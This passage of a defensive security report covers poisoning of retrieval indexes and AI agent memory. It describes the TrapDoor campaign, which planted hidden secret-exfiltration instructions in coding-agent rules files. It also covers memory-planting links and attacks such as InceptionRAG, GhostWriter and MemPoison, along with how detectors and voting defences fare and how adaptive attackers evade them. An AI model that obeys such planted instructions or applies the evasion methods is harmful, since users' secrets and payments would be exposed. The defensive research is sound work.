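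The count of 50 prompts is also a poor measure of how common the practice is. Microsoft counted different wordings, not messages or users, so each prompt could have reached any number of people. It looked at links in email and could have missed any that appeared only on websites. The count also doesn't show what share of "Summarize with AI" buttons contain a memory instruction, and most of these buttons may well be harmless.

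Microsoft has commercial interests in the subject, since it sells the security software it recommends for finding these links and its own Copilot is among the targets. It says it has added protections to Copilot and, in several cases, could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Users can also read and delete saved memories in Copilot's settings. The report describes no comparable tests or fixes for the other companies' assistants.

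### TrapDoor and the files that coding agents obey

Criminals have also tried to plant text for AI agents. In May 2026, the security company Socket uncovered TrapDoor, a campaign that spread more than 34 malicious software packages through three public libraries from which programmers download code. The packages stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and cloud service keys, and especially targeted developers working on cryptocurrency and AI (The Hacker News, 2026).

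Some of the packages also planted hidden instructions in `CLAUDE.md` and `.cursorrules` files, which contain standing instructions for the coding assistants Claude Code and Cursor. The hidden instructions were to run a supposed security scan that would find secrets and send them to the attackers. As in Cisco's demonstration, software wrote the instructions into the files. Developers normally write these files, so they are not quite agent memory, but the agent reads them in later sessions just as it reads its own notes.

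The attackers also proposed changes containing such files to popular open-source AI projects, including LangChain and Langflow. This method required no malicious package. If the maintainers had accepted a change, anyone who opened the project with a coding assistant could have loaded the instructions. Socket thinks the attackers were probably testing whether this would work.

TrapDoor's tampering is well documented and shows that criminals consider these files worth attacking, but The Hacker News reports no case in which an assistant followed the planted instructions. The main theft didn't depend on these files, since the malware searched for secrets by itself.

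### No traced financial loss

None of these cases includes a financial loss traced to corpus or memory poisoning. Microsoft knew of no customers harmed through EchoLeak, and in its report on promotional links it identified no user who bought anything because of a planted memory. SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, found no definitive list of victims or figure for losses in public reporting on TrapDoor. Even if a loss figure were published, investigators would have to separate what the malware stole from what an AI assistant disclosed.

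The lack of a traced loss is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. A biased recommendation looks like any other, and investigators have little to find if the system doesn't log its memory writes. A company that paid the false Halden account would probably report ordinary invoice fraud, and might never check whether the clerk got the account number from an assistant that had read a planted email.

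## Protecting the document index

A company can stop a planted passage when a document enters the index, when the retriever returns passages, just before the model answers, or while it answers. If all of these fail, the company has to trace the wrong answer to its source and remove it. Researchers have concentrated on the later steps. Among 135 works published up to April 2026, Xu and colleagues count 42 attacks that begin with text entering the document store but only four defences that act on the store. Two trace bad passages after an attack, and the other two deal with provenance, the record of where a passage came from.

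### Checks before a document enters

The most basic control limits who can add each type of document to the index. A company might accept travel policies only from the human resources department and suppliers' bank details only from the accounting system. An email announcing a new bank account for Halden, the pump supplier, could then enter the index as correspondence but not as a supplier record. This keeps outsiders from tampering with the most sensitive records, but it does not stop a dishonest employee with edit rights or someone using a stolen password.

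Having a second person review each new document protects against a dishonest employee, but the work grows with the number of documents. At two minutes each, 500 new documents a day would take almost 17 hours to review, so most companies could review only the few pages where an error would do the most damage. A reviewer may also miss white text on a white page unless the import program shows them the extracted text, which is what the model will process.

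Source records keep each passage's author, date, original file and route into the index. They don't stop attacks by themselves, but every later check that uses a passage's source relies on them. The receiving system has to create the record, because an attacker can write any claim of origin into a planted text. AuthChain's documents, for example, contain invented institutional endorsements and recent dates.

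A digital signature is a code that a program calculates from a document and a secret key. If anybody changes the document afterwards, the code no longer matches. Signing protects an approved policy from later tampering, but it doesn't show that the policy is right, and a thief with the key can sign a false one. With version records, the system can mark the €130 hotel policy as superseded when human resources publishes the €160 limit, and keep the old copy in case an administrator needs to restore it. Few emails or support tickets will be signed, so an index that accepted only signed documents would exclude much of what makes the assistant useful.

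### Limits on what the retriever returns

Access controls exist mainly for confidentiality, but they also limit whom a planted passage can reach. If only support staff can read customer tickets, a false bank account number in a ticket won't reach an accounts clerk. Access controls don't stop a file that the attacker has shared with colleagues, as the saleswoman in the Copilot example did. They can even help the attacker if the clerk can read the planted file but not the genuine contract.

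Source weighting ranks passages by where they came from as well as by similarity. Xu and colleagues list one such method, RA-RAG, which weights sources by credibility. A simple version multiplies each passage's similarity score by a weight for its source. In the earlier hotel example, the best planted text scored 0.98 and the current policy 0.93. If official policies have a weight of 1 and support tickets 0.7, a planted ticket's score drops to 0.69, below both the current policy and the old one (0.86). The weights would also lower the score of a genuine email announcing a new limit before anyone had updated the policy page, and a false document in the official folder would keep its full score.

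A limit on near-duplicates stops one text from filling several of the top *k* places. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discards the lower-ranked of any two passages with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. In a test that added near-identical copies of correct passages to an unpoisoned index, this rule removed 2.2 passages per question, and accuracy stayed at 90%. The rule needs little computation, but attackers can easily vary their wording to avoid it. It could also discard a genuine document. A copy of the travel policy with only the number changed might be similar enough to trigger the rule, and if the copy ranked higher, the system would discard the genuine policy. A safer rule would keep the passage from the more trusted source.

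### Filters that look for suspicious passages

A filter can also drop passages after retrieval, before the model receives them. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built FilterRAG on the idea that a text written to meet both the retrieval and generation conditions will be unusually full of words from the question and its answer. A small language model first answers the question from each passage alone. The filter then calculates

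$$\text{density}(d)=\frac{\sum_{w\in(q\oplus a)\cap d}\mathrm{Freq}(w,d)}{\mathrm{UniqueWords}(d)}$$

for each passage $d$, where $q$ is the question and $a$ is the small model's answer. The top counts how often the passage uses words close in meaning to those in the question or answer. The bottom counts the different words in the passage. FilterRAG discards any passage whose density reaches a set threshold.

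In the test, each question came with two planted PoisonedRAG texts and two unpoisoned passages, and the answering model received at most two of the four. The table shows how the threshold affected results on MS-MARCO with GPT-4, which answered 85.1% of the questions correctly when nothing was planted.

| Threshold | Planted share of the passages the model received | Attack success | Correct answers |
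|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 62.4% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 9% | 84.0% |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 20% | 76.4% |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 54% | 28.0% |

A strict threshold removes legitimate passages along with planted ones. Edemacu and colleagues give no separate false-alarm rate, but they attribute the remaining loss of accuracy to these mistakes. That loss reached 7.5 points on Natural Questions with GPT-3.5. A threshold of 0.2 is clearly best in their tests, but a company would have to pick one without knowing what an attacker will send. Its own files might also need a different value, since a help page that repeats an employee's question and answers it in one line looks much like a PoisonedRAG text.

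GuardRAG compares the passages with one another instead. It retrieves ten passages where an ordinary system would retrieve five, removes near-duplicates and sorts the rest into groups with similar embeddings. Each group of at least three receives a suspicion score

$$S=\cos(q,\mu)\cdot\log(n+1)\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ is the centre of the group, $n$ the number of passages in it and $\sigma$ their average distance from the centre. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A large, tight group close to the question scores highest, and GuardRAG deletes the top-scoring group.

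With five planted texts per question, GuardRAG removed 87% to 100% of the planted passages and 0% to 10% of the honest ones, depending on the attack and dataset. Average attack success across six models was between 0.8% and 16.2%. Without an attack, GuardRAG wrongly removed 11.4% of honest passages. That figure rose to 35.6% when several honest passages made the same point in different words, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. This is a serious weakness for company files, where a policy, an intranet summary and a guide for new staff may all give the same hotel limit. GuardRAG also ignores groups of one or two passages, so a single planted text like CorruptRAG's will usually get through.

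TRACE, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, raises an alarm instead of deleting passages. It measures the influence of each token $x_i$ in a passage as

$$\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x_{1:n})\rVert_2$$

A token's influence is how much a small change to its embedding would alter the probability that the model begins its reply with a stock phrase $y$, such as "Yes, the answer is:". TRACE looks for influential words that recur in several passages, then repeats the calculation with those words in place of the stock phrase. It raises an alarm if the same words still stand out. In its balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of poisoned retrievals and raised false alarms on 13% of clean ones. The false-alarm rate was 39% on 17 clean sets in which at least three honest passages supported the right answer.

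Even a 13% false-alarm rate is too high for everyday use. Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 questions a month and retrieves planted text for ten of them. TRACE would catch about nine of the ten and raise about 1,300 false alarms. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a company that rents its model doesn't have. The team tested it only on PoisonedRAG.

How well a filter works depends heavily on how many planted texts it faces. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested a detector that looks for unusual retrieval scores. When one of five passages was planted, the detector intercepted 59 of the 60 answers containing the attacker's target. When all five were planted, it intercepted none, probably because there were no scores from genuine passages left for comparison. Most tests are also narrow in other ways. *RAGuard* (2026), a layered defence against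 false facts, does not cover hidden instructions, trigger phrases or attempts to shift opinion.

### Answering from each passage and voting

The system can also limit each passage's influence on the answer. The easiest method to try is instructing the model to be wary of unreliable evidence, but this backfired in Dahal and Xiong's tests on a small Llama model. With one planted passage, the instruction raised the share of replies endorsing the false answer from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. Changing the system's design can be more effective. The same planted texts misled Korn's agent, which searches repeatedly, about half as often as they misled plain RAG.

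RobustRAG, published in 2024, was an early design with a mathematical guarantee. The model answers from each passage separately, and a program combines the answers. A planted passage, however persuasive, can therefore affect only the answer drawn from it. RobustRAG combines keywords or next-word predictions from the separate answers, but a simple vote works on the same principle.

Suppose the retriever returns ten passages for the hotel question. Without an attack, six lead to €160, two to €130, and two to no answer. An attacker adds one text. At worst, it pushes out a passage that supported €160 and adds a vote for €130. The count is then five to three, and the answer is still €160. A second planted text could bring the count to four all, and the guarantee is gone. In general, if the right answer has $a$ votes before the attack and its closest rival has $b$, the right answer is certain to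 survive $m$ planted texts only if

$$a-b>2m$$

because each text can take one vote from the right answer and give one to the rival.

According to Xu and colleagues, RobustRAG could guarantee a correct answer for 69–71% of questions in a multiple-choice set, but only 31–38% in an open-answer set from the same source. The guarantee requires genuine evidence to clearly outweigh planted evidence.

Company files will often lack that margin. Halden's account number may appear in only one genuine document, while the other nine passages concern deliveries and pump parts. The right answer then leads by one vote, but the guarantee against even one planted text requires a lead of more than two. The false email would tie with the genuine record, and two false emails would outvote it. Voting does not help with rare facts unless the system also gives more weight to trusted sources.

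Voting also needs ten model calls instead of one, and it works poorly when the answer depends on several documents. For example, one passage might say that contractors follow the rules for grade 3 employees, and another might give the grade 3 hotel limit. Neither passage alone is enough to determine a contractor's limit.

*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second search to add evidence. It first draws a candidate answer from each passage found in the initial search. It then rewrites the question around each candidate, searches again and writes the final answer from the new passages and the model's own knowledge. The second search leaves out the passages that produced the candidates, so that a planted text can't serve as evidence for its own claim. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the new passages may also contain planted text. The design has a worse problem when a fact appears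 in a single company document, because it would exclude the only genuine source from the final answer.

### Attacks designed around these defences

Two attacks from September 2026 target the assumptions behind filtering and voting. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) observed that the planted texts in older attacks are easy to group because they resemble one another. Their attack plants five texts that support the same false answer in different styles, and one of the texts also casts doubt on the evidence for the right answer. The table shows attack success on 100 HotpotQA questions, averaged over three open models, when the attacker could not query the retriever or see inside it.

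| Defence | How it works | PoisonedRAG | Divide and Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| TrustRAG | Groups similar passages, then checks conflicts against the model's own knowledge | 2.3% | 29.0% |
| SeCon-RAG | Filters by group and meaning, then checks for conflicts | 2.3% | 26.3% |
| Astute RAG | Compares passages with the model's own knowledge | 48.0% | 63.0% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from each passage separately | 68.3% | 69.7% |
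| ReliabilityRAG | Keeps a set of passages that agree | 92.7% | 92.3% |

TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG still stopped most attacks, but their low attack success rates against PoisonedRAG poorly predicted their results against the new attack. The attackers received no feedback from any defence, so an attacker who could practise against TrustRAG might do better. When Jiao and colleagues let an attacker use feedback from GuardRAG's filter to choose which texts to plant, the attack success rate rose to 23%, still below the 77% with no defence.

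The poor results for RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG are weaker evidence about real systems. The attacker planted five texts for the five places in the retrieved results, so the false answer often had all the votes. A guarantee that requires most of the retrieved texts to be honest can't apply in that case.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, planted two texts among ten retrieved passages, which left the defences more genuine passages to work with. Neither planted text states the false answer. In the paper's example, one says that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic Games, and the other says that the same country won the 2018 World Cup. A model that combines them concludes that Argentina won the World Cup. The ranges below cover three public datasets, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the answers.

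| Defence | PoisonedRAG, two texts | InceptionRAG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3–76.2% | 83.3–90.3% |
| FilterRAG | 3.4–37.0% | 15.3–57.0% |
| RAGDefender, which groups similar passages | 1.0–13.0% | 24.4–42.3% |
| RAGForensics, which has a language model judge the passages | 8.2–13.4% | 48.0–54.0% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 20.1–65.0% | 56.5–78.6% |

A defence's success rate means little without the number of planted texts, because the ratio of planted to honest passages strongly affects the result. In the *Divide and Doubt* tests, PoisonedRAG succeeded against RAGDefender 92% of the time with five planted texts for five retrieval places. Here, with two planted texts for ten places, it succeeded at most 13% of the time. The models also differed, which may explain part of the gap.

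InceptionRAG's figures favour the attacker because the method tries up to 25 versions of its texts per question, using the assistant's replies to adjust them. An outsider usually can't question a company's internal assistant, and without these adjustments, the success rate with no defence fell to between 22% and 65%. But stronger models may be more vulnerable because they are better at combining the two statements. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 88% of the time with Gemini and 46% with the much smaller Llama-2-7B.

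Voting suits this attack because it keeps the two halves apart. The InceptionRAG team's voting defence, HODOR, lowered attack success across datasets and models, but it also made the system noticeably less accurate on HotpotQA, where legitimate questions also require combining facts. Combining several measures may be the best a company can do. *SilentRetrieval* (2026), another attack study, found that light filters were insufficient by themselves and that combining defences at retrieval and generation gave the strongest protection.

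### Tracing and removing a planted passage

Recovery begins when somebody notices a wrong answer, and its extent depends on what the system logged. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, record the question, the identifiers of the retrieved passages, the exact text placed in the prompt and the reply. Document names alone would not be enough, because a file may have changed since it was retrieved.

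One program traces a wrong answer by reloading the logged prompt, blanking out one passage and running the model again. If the wrong answer disappears, that passage probably caused it. The program then repeats the test on sentences and phrases within the passage, narrowing the cause to a few words. It tests at most five passages, five sentences and 12 phrases per round, so an investigation takes a few dozen model calls. It doesn't need access to the model's internals.

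Cui and Liu scored the result with character F1, which is 1 when the program marks exactly the planted characters and 0 when it marks none of them. Averaged over six models, the score ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO, depending on the attack. These scores cover only wrong answers that the program could match to text in a retrieved passage. Marking the exact characters is useful if somebody has altered one number in a long policy, because an administrator can restore that number and keep the rest.

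The program shows which text the answer depended on, but not whether that text is false or who put it there. A person still has to check the travel policy or call Halden. TRACE's alarms often include the attacker's target answer (about 81% of the time in the balanced setting), which could help an administrator search for that answer elsewhere in the index.

Deleting one passage may not be enough. If an attacker planted ten texts and the retriever returns five, removing those five brings up the other five. RAGForensics therefore repeats the search and has a language model check the new results until none looks poisoned. InceptionRAG's texts often pass that check. Blanking out text might work better against InceptionRAG, because its false conclusion needs both halves, but Cui and Liu did not test this attack.

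An administrator has to remove the poisoned passages, the original file, and any stored answers that the assistant might reuse. Re-indexing the affected documents is usually enough, but if nobody knows how many documents the attacker changed, the company can restore an earlier copy of the index and re-import newer files from trusted sources. Some legitimate updates will be missing for a while.

The last step is to find people who have already relied on the false text. Suppose the Halden email arrived on 3 March and a clerk reported it on 20 April. A search of the logs for the email's identifier might find 31 answers for which the system retrieved it. Running those questions again without the email would show which answers change, and the company could then warn the clerks concerned and check their payments. The company should also search other documents for the false number, in case staff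 have copied it. This work requires months of stored prompts and answers, which are confidential and need their own protection.

### Honest errors and outdated files

Protective measures differ a lot in how well they also catch ordinary mistakes. Those that do are easier to justify, because most companies will have to deal with an outdated policy long before they have to deal with an attacker.

| Measure | Use against honest errors and outdated files | Evidence |
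|---|---|---|
| Edit rights | Some: fewer unofficial copies, but authorised staff still make mistakes | Common practice, few controlled tests |
| Review and version records | Good, if reviewers check facts and somebody marks old versions | Common practice, few controlled tests |
| Source weighting | Good when an unofficial copy competes with the official one | Mostly public question sets |
| FilterRAG and GuardRAG | Little: they look for signs of an attack, not for falsehood | Public question sets only |
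| Voting | Mixed: three copies of the old hotel policy can outvote one current copy | Public question sets only |
| Tracing and answer logs | Good: the cause of the error makes no difference to the search | Tracing tested on public question sets only |

A company can make up for some of the missing evidence by testing a defence on a private copy of its own index. Dahal and Xiong's method compares four answers to each question, with and without planted text and with the defence on and off. This reveals wrong answers that the defence itself introduces, which an attack success rate can hide. With one planted passage on HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 replies and added it to 20 others, so it seemed to have no net benefit. The researchers read those 40 replies and found 16 genuine rescues and six genuine new failures. In the other 14 replies where the attacker's answer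 had been added, it was mentioned only to be questioned or rejected. A company that counts matching words without reading the replies could therefore discard a defence that works.

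## Protecting agent memory

A company can stop a false memory when the agent reads outside text, when it saves a note, when a later session loads the note, or when the agent is about to act on it. Prompt-injection detectors work at the first of these points by checking incoming text for instructions that should not be there, so they are much less useful when the text contains none.

### What prompt-injection detectors miss

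Dash and colleagues tested four detectors on their memory attacks and then retrained or adapted three of them to detect memory poisoning. Weak-signal attacks contain no explicit command to save anything.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |
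| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model, did best, but adapting it made it slightly worse. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural. Retraining helped the other two detectors, as PIGuard caught far more weak-signal attacks and CommandSans raised far fewer false alarms. But all three adapted detectors caught between 42% and 47% of weak-signal attacks, so more training of this kind may not help much.

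Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, found an even larger gap. In their GhostWriter attack, an outsider sends an email or calendar invitation and the agent saves its contents, which later make the agent copy in a stranger or leak information. They wrote each attack once as a command and once as a polite request or false statement. PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85% of the commands and 6% of the requests and statements. DataFilter caught no attacks in either form.

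An input filter cannot detect a plausible false fact, such as the delivery note's claim about Nordpost, because only an outside record such as the carrier contract could show that it is false. An agent with access to that contract could look up the carrier each time and would not need to remember it.

### Warning the model about outside text

Pulipaka and colleagues tried to make the model itself more careful. They compared four defences:

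- **Plain hardening** adds an instruction to the system prompt not to form memories from requests in outside content.
- **Optimised hardening** uses a program called GEPA to keep rewriting that instruction against attacks that get past it.
- **Marking** puts outside content between tags that label it as untrusted, with a strict reminder not to save anything from it.
- **Plain hardening with marking** combines the two.

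They tested each defence against their original attack template and against an adaptive attacker, who repeated the template search with access to the defended prompt format. The table covers attack goals that change how the assistant responds. It shows the share of false memories saved under the original attack before the arrow and under the adaptive attack after it.

| Model | No defence | Plain hardening | Optimised hardening | Marking | Plain hardening with marking |
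|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% → 93.2% | 0.0% → 2.6% | 69.6% → 84.0% | 16.0% → 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% → 90.4% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 1.8% → 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% → 6.6% | None under either attack | None under either attack | None under either attack |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | None under either attack | None under either attack | None under either attack | 0.0% → 0.2% |
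| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% → 98.8% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 4.8% → 3.2% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% → 96.6% | 0.4% → 25.2% | 78.8% → 67.4% | 68.2% → 56.4% |

The optimised instruction looked nearly perfect as a defence until the attacker adapted. Kimi then saved 64.6% of the false memories. For goals that change an agent's actions, Kimi's rate under the same defence rose from 2.5% to 37.5%.

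In several cells the adaptive attack did worse than the original. A real attacker would use whichever template worked better, so the higher of the two figures is the safer guide. By that measure, every model except DeepSeek had at least one defence that kept the rate below 4%. DeepSeek's best result was 25.2% (the paper's text gives 21.8%). GPT-5.4 did best with the optimised instruction, while GPT-5.5 and Kimi did best with plain hardening and marking together, so a company would have to test these defences on its own model, and again whenever it changes models.

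Neither hardening instruction stopped the models from saving memories when a user directly asked them to. A harder case is a clerk who wants the agent to remember the delivery dates in a supplier's email, because these defences discourage that kind of memory.

These results also apply only to models that save their own memories. If a separate memory manager processes the conversation later, an instruction to the assistant doesn't control what the manager saves.

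Pulipaka and colleagues had promising results with two kinds of detection. In the first, a language model scans documents for planted text and removes it. Gemma-4-26B scored above 0.96 for locating that text. The second uses activation probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal numbers, which reached an AUROC above 0.95 with as few as 125 training documents. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned document gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

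A company can't work out from an AUROC how many false alarms to expect, and if it rents its model, it usually can't read the model's internal numbers. Moving a probe from one model to another gave AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.54 without an alignment step and 0.74 to 0.85 with one. The planted texts in these tests were all written to make the assistant save something, so the good scores may not hold for text that only states a false fact.

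Zhang and colleagues, who developed the one-email attack MemGhost, similarly found that existing defences (prompt instructions, memory filters and content tags) all reduced the attack's success, but even the best single defence left a significant risk.

### Narrow rules on what the agent may store

Dash and colleagues recommend precise limits on what an agent may save instead of vague policies such as "save whatever is useful". They cite OpenClaw's lower write rate than Hermes's, but this is weak evidence for the limits because the two agents also differ in other ways and nobody changed the policy of either one.

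Torres and colleagues tested such rules directly with AM-Sentry, a defence that has language models score each candidate memory before the agent saves it. The loosest of its three levels asks only whether the memory will be useful. The middle level scores four properties from 0 to 1: future usefulness *u*, reliability *r*, how identifiable and trustworthy the origin is *o*, and type *t*, which is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. It then calculates

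$$U=0.6u+0.4r,\qquad V=t\,(1-o)$$

and saves the memory if the usefulness score *U* is above 0.4 and the vulnerability score *V* is below 0.6.

These formulas can let the agent save false information. Suppose an email gives a false bank account for the pump supplier Halden. If the judge classes the account details as essential contact information from a client, with medium reliability, then *U* = 0.8 and *V* = 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05, so the agent saves them. A memory that the judge classes as a fact always has *V* = 0, whoever sent it. Even an explicit instruction from a client has a *V* of only 0.5.

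The strictest level uses a seven-item checklist and rejects any memory that scores below 0.6 for harmlessness, whatever its other scores. The other six items cover sensitive data, source trust, contradictions, instructions, verifiability and future use. A second model then checks for signs that a prompt injection manipulated the model that did the scoring. The system can also screen saved memories again at retrieval, before a later session uses them.

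Torres and colleagues tested GhostWriter on five memory systems with four models. Without a defence, about 98% of the planted texts entered memory, and the attack had an average activation rate of about 60%. For the polite versions, the middle level still let in at least 70% with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strictest level let in an average of 15% across those two models and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B, apparently because it could not handle the detailed checklist. With the retrieval screen added, fewer than 12% of attacks on the three stronger models changed the agent's behaviour, compared with an average of 20% on Llama.

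The protections made the agents only slightly less useful on the researchers' own test, which simulated five days of office work, including changed deadlines and meeting times. With the A-Mem memory system, the strictest rules or the screen lowered some models' scores for matching a reference answer by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents chose tools about as accurately as before. Llama lost more accuracy because it rejected many legitimate memories.

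Five days is a short time for a memory system meant mainly to be useful months later. The attackers also didn't know about AM-Sentry, and its creators chose the weights by intuition. Pulipaka and colleagues' results for Kimi show how much a low rate can rise once an attacker adapts.

### Memories that are harmful only together

A rule that judges one memory at a time can also miss an attack split across several memories. The July 2026 benchmark *MemPoison* (not the attack of the same name) measures this weakness with 1,227 cases. For example, an attacker might send three messages over a week, mentioning in one that Halden has two bank accounts, claiming in another that payments to the second account clear faster, and giving that account's number in the last. Each message looks like ordinary business information, but an agent that retrieves all three may pay the wrong account.

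The benchmark also includes memories that take effect only when triggered, such as a note to send a copy of the month-end financial report to an outside address. The table shows how often the attacker's answer appeared, averaged over ten models.

| Defence | One false memory | Several that combine | One that waits for a trigger | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
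| Weighting memories by source | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Filter for unusual memories | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 94.0% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Language model judges each write | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

The paper describes a structural blind spot in checks at the time of saving, but its figures support a milder claim. The consistency check stopped about nine tenths of the otherwise successful single-memory attacks, more than half of the combined attacks and almost two thirds of the triggered ones. A triggered memory can also be visible when the agent saves it. The instruction to copy an outsider on a report is already there in full, even though it takes effect later.

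Source weighting did almost nothing against a single false memory but worked well against combinations, probably because a combined attack needs all its parts in the context window at once, so the defence only has to keep one of them out. Once the agent had retrieved every part, the attack changed the answer in 83.6% of cases.

### User approval and expiry

Asking the user to approve each memory would let a person check content from an email before it is stored, but the protection depends on how the question is asked. In Dash and colleagues' tests, the attack that waited for the user to say "yes" to an ordinary question was among the most successful. A safer prompt would show the exact text to be saved and its source, in a window that the agent's output can't change.

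A survey by Lin and colleagues, most of whom work for the memory software company MemTensor, describes two systems that use human checks. VerificAgent has people check candidate memories before the agent may rely on them. PerMIT asks the user to confirm an exact value for use with a particular tool, and its designers have a machine-checked proof that the core design protects actions for a single user. Such a proof can show that the software enforces confirmation, but not that the user checks the value first, for example by comparing an account number with an old invoice.

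Expiry limits how long a false memory can do harm, but the evidence for it as a security measure is indirect. *MemGuard* (2026), a system for managing an agent's memory, scores memories for reliability and retires outdated or conflicting ones. It raised success on ordinary tasks by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points over the strongest earlier memory method tested. This suggests a company can retire memories without making the agent less useful, but task success doesn't measure protection against an attacker.

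How a system measures a memory's age also matters. Lin and colleagues warn that a system that keeps frequently used memories may preserve a false one and discard genuine ones. They also cite Zombie Agents, an attack in which later memory updates renew the planted text. A safer design would measure age from the date of the original email and give every summary of it the same expiry date.

### Provenance and separate stores

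Provenance is more useful in memory if it covers the whole chain from the original text to the latest note. *MemLineage* (2026) explains that when an agent summarises a poisoned email, the agent really did write the summary, so without a record of its source it looks like a summary of a safe email. MemLineage signs each entry and records which earlier entries it came from. According to Lin and colleagues, it uses this record to control sensitive actions, but its guarantee holds only if the system scores the important links between entries above a set threshold.

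As with signed documents, a valid signature doesn't make an entry true. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) gives the example of a hijacked plugin that has permission to write to memory, so its false entries carry valid signatures.

The memory system can also weight entries by source, as an index can with documents. *Membrane* (2026) tested this on a safety filter's memory, not an ordinary agent's. Entries an attacker had written directly into the store appeared in 3.5% to 9.2% of retrievals at full weight, and in none when unchecked entries had a weight of 0.1.

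The weak result for source weighting in *MemPoison* shows that this doesn't always carry over to an agent's everyday memory. Lin and colleagues also report a study by Karunanidhi (2026) in which stronger penalties for untrusted sources could restore accuracy but could also exclude legitimate evidence. A purchasing agent learns most of what it knows about suppliers from the suppliers, so a heavy penalty on outside sources would deprive it of much useful information.

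Dash and colleagues propose storing outside content separately from what the user has said, but they did not test this. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) points out that saved text often returns in the system prompt, which models trust highly, and so bypasses defences that inspect only tool results. The agent would therefore also need to load the separate store of outside content as untrusted data.

Better evidence supports separating users from one another. Lin and colleagues describe MemLeak, a set of experiments with invented users. Either dividing the store or checking who owned each entry stopped one user's memories from reaching another. The experiments tested privacy, but either measure should also keep a false note in one clerk's stored memories from reaching colleagues.

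### Checks on memories after the write

A-MemGuard, published in 2025, compares memories with one another when the agent retrieves them. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) explains that A-MemGuard works out the reasoning each memory leads to, removes memories whose reasoning departs from the consensus, and stores a lesson about each failure to guide later actions.

Suppose the agent retrieves five memories about paying Halden. Four lead to the old account and one to a new account, so A-MemGuard drops the fifth. This works well against a single planted note, but if Halden had changed banks, A-MemGuard would remove the only correct memory.

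An attacker can also shift the consensus in favor of false entries. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) found that A-MemGuard is effective against attacks that plant few entries but fails when an attack called FARMA floods the memory with consistent forgeries. *MemForm* (2026) notes that the check is undefined for a single record, which has nothing to be compared with. Torres and colleagues argue that the check doesn't suit memories that hold plain facts, because these have no comparable lines of reasoning.

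*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95% of attacks and slows the system by about 15%. The survey says A-MemGuard checks memories before the agent saves them, but the other accounts say it checks them after retrieval, so it is unclear which design these figures apply to.

OWASP's Agent Memory Guard, from June 2026, is a free program that a company can install between an agent and its memory. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, the program checks every read and write with a series of detectors and a file of rules. Kiteworks' *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* lists five detectors, which look for prompt injection, leaked personal data or secrets, tampering with protected fields, changes to stored text, and entries of unusual size.

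Kiteworks, a security vendor, reports that the program caught 92.5% of attacks with no false alarms and a median delay of 59 microseconds. Kiteworks doesn't describe the test cases, and one test without false alarms doesn't support its claim that the program will never block a legitimate memory. A large language model needs far longer than 59 microseconds to judge a text, so the detectors probably rely on simple rules and would let the false Nordpost claim through. They may be better at catching another program that edits stored notes without going through the agent, as in Cisco's attack on Claude Code. Editing a note changes its SHA-256 hash, a short code calculated from the text, so the security program can detect the edit by comparing the old and new hashes.

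### What a memory may authorise

A company can also limit how an agent uses its memories, on the assumption that some false ones will get through. For example, the agent may use a memory to help draft a payment, but never as approval for the payment or as grounds for changing anyone's permissions.

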